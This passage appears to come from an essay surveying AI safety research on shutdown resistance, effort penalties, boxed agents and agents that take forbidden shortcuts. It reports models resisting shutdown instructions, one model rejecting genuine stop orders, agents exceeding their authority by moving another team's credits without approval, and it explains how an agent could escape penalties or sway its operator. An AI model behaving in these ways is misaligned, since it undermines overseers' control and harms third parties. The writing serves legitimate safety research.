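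The experimental results are mixed. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked on mathematics problems and learned partway that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models, which suggests much of it came from conflicting instructions.

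In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), agents received security alerts that carried the correct code and told them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Opus took them for manipulation attempts because they arrived as user messages rather than system messages. Caution about false instructions is useful elsewhere, but here it led Opus to reject genuine orders to stop.

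Another approach is to train an agent not to care how long it runs. Thorstad discusses a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button lengthened the game. The training rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as they could however long the game lasted, and for making each possible game length equally likely. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

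A time cap would normally give an agent a reason to extend its own deadline, but an agent like this has none. Thorstad objects that it performs worse when a longer run is the right choice. If a short game yields one coin and a long game ten, a fully neutral agent averages 5.5 coins, whereas an ordinary agent would press the button for the long game and collect ten. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. An agent pursuing uncertain leads would drop good ones half the time when only a longer run could confirm them.

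### Penalties on thinking

Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes a penalty on computation, which would lead an agent to settle for a good enough plan. This is a form of mild optimisation, which means pursuing a goal without using every available means to the fullest. Plans to acquire great power are presumably rare and take a long search to find, so an agent that searches less should find fewer of them.

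A penalty on computation might also lead an agent to switch itself off. Once the penalty for further computation outweighs the benefit, the agent does best by computing as little as possible, which would work against any incentive to stay on.

Like other penalties, this one may have loopholes, but Kinniment argues that the penalty itself makes an agent less likely to find them, because finding a loophole also takes thought. Suppose 201 plans are good enough, and one of them would let the agent escape the penalty. An agent that compares all 201 will choose that one, since it scores best. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds will choose it only about once in 201 decisions.

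This protection becomes less reliable as the agent makes more decisions. If the odds of escape are the same at every decision, the chance that the agent has escaped is 5% after 10 decisions, 39% after 100 and 92% after 500. Kinniment accepts that a constant risk at each step makes escape almost certain eventually, so the method needs a very low risk, a limited number of steps or some other safeguard.

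The change could also come suddenly, after the operator has seen steady, moderate behaviour for a long time. The agent was mild only because of the penalty, so once it escapes the penalty, it goes back to looking for the best plan by any means. A partial escape somewhat reduces the penalty for thinking, which makes it easier for the agent to work out how to escape completely.

An agent would most likely get around a limit on effort by delegating, and delegation is hard to define. The penalty should count the thinking of any helpers or successors the agent creates, but not all the thinking that people later do as a result of its work. Kinniment doesn't expect a simple version of the penalty to keep real agents mild, though she considers the general direction promising.

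Like Linsefors's penalty on time, a penalty on effort can favour a harmful shortcut, such as taking resources without permission. Suppose two plans each earn 100. One requests approval and takes 20 steps, while the other uses another team's money without asking and takes 2. An agent that ignores effort is indifferent between them, but with a penalty of 1 per step, taking the money is worth 98 and requesting approval is worth 80. Kinniment notes that a penalty on computation will favour simple, quick strategies in general. The penalty therefore has to include the harm a plan does to others, or a separate rule has to forbid harmful plans.

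Thorstad repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, the model refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent, but the example does show that an agent's other values would have to restrain it when it is in a hurry, because the time limit encourages the harmful plan.

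### An agent with nothing to gain outside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, BoMAI, whose setup is meant to make power over the outside world useless to it, without limiting its effort. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The work is divided into episodes, and BoMAI acts to maximize only the current episode's reward. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave, so BoMAI can affect the outside world only after that episode's rewards are final.

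In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead of BoMAI, with a probability proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain, capped at 1. Since BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the mentor takes over less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The proof assumes that BoMAI's initial hypotheses include true descriptions of the world and of how the mentor chooses. This requires so many hypotheses that no real computer could run the algorithm. The safety argument needs a further assumption about BoMAI's models of the world. Even with it, the agent is only probably unambitious in the limit, with no guarantee for the early episodes.

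BoMAI's design deals with the gap in the bound on resources by removing the reward for investigating or acting on a lead outside the room. But it doesn't limit how much BoMAI can think, and BoMAI still has an incentive to influence the operator, who sets its rewards. The design also suits only work that someone can finish inside a sealed room. BoMAI could help diagnose the shop's checkout fault, but it couldn't test a repair on the live site.

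### What agents do when the proper route fails

In Azarm and colleagues' benchmark, seven models worked as administrators of a simulated Linux server. They received ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each, and completed 2,800 task runs altogether. A language model flagged 51 cases in which a model's actions seemed to go beyond what the task required, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all runs. After this review, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before it, the average rate for acquiring resources was 0.87%.

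Much of Gemini's figure seems to come from hallucination. Gemini often started later tasks in the queue before anyone had assigned them, guessing from their names what they required. An agent can evidently exceed its authority because it has imagined an assignment, without any plan to gain power.

Power-seeking was more common in longer runs, with a rate of 8.7% in runs of 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in runs of 5 turns or fewer. This gap overstates the case for tight limits, because longer runs also give an agent more chances to do something improper. Per turn, the difference is less than threefold, and harder tasks probably account for some of it. Grok 4 Fast typically gave up on a hard task after 4 or 5 turns. It had the lowest rate of power-seeking but completed at most 43% of its tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 75% to 81%.

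In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) come closer to testing what happens when a budget runs out. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases.

In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud credits. When the official route was blocked, scaling down the team's services still left it 500 credits short. An extension would take 72 hours, and the team had only 6. In one run, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's account without the finance department's approval and wrote that the department would reconcile the transfer later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

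Across all seven tasks, blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Calling the task critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Agents seem to respond more to how useful an extra resource would be, as expected from the shadow price, than to how urgent the task sounds.

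A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks where agents had taken shortcuts most often. When the official route was blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving them an accepted way to report the obstacle cut this to 4 of 18. Reminding them of the policy had the same effect, as did stating it more explicitly. These samples are small, and the researchers chose the tasks because their shortcut rates were high.

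None of these studies isolates the effect of a budget. Azarm and colleagues used the same limit of 25 turns throughout, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the whole official route instead of varying how much the agent could spend. A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks under a loose cap, a tight cap and a price per unit of effort, and count how often they took resources without permission.

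### Giving an agent permission to quit

An agent can also stop because its instructions allow or require it to. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models in 144 simulated situations, such as managing bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out important details. Some agents received only the ordinary instructions, some were also told they could quit at any time, and some were told they had to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

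Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The option to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The requirement to quit in risky cases raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Safety, ordinary instructions | Safety, required to quit | Helpfulness, ordinary instructions | Helpfulness, required to quit | Tasks quit when required |
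|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet lost almost no helpfulness although it quit most of its tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Claude's low starting helpfulness score is consistent with that inference, but the result may not hold for agents that would usually have succeeded. GPT-5 started with much higher scores and gained less.

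The safety score covers mistakes such as sending money to the wrong account, so it doesn't measure power-seeking directly. The instructions also told agents to quit because of possible harm, not to save effort. A penalty on effort would not have had the same result. Unlocking a door for the wrong person takes one tool call, so an agent that quits at that point saves almost no effort.
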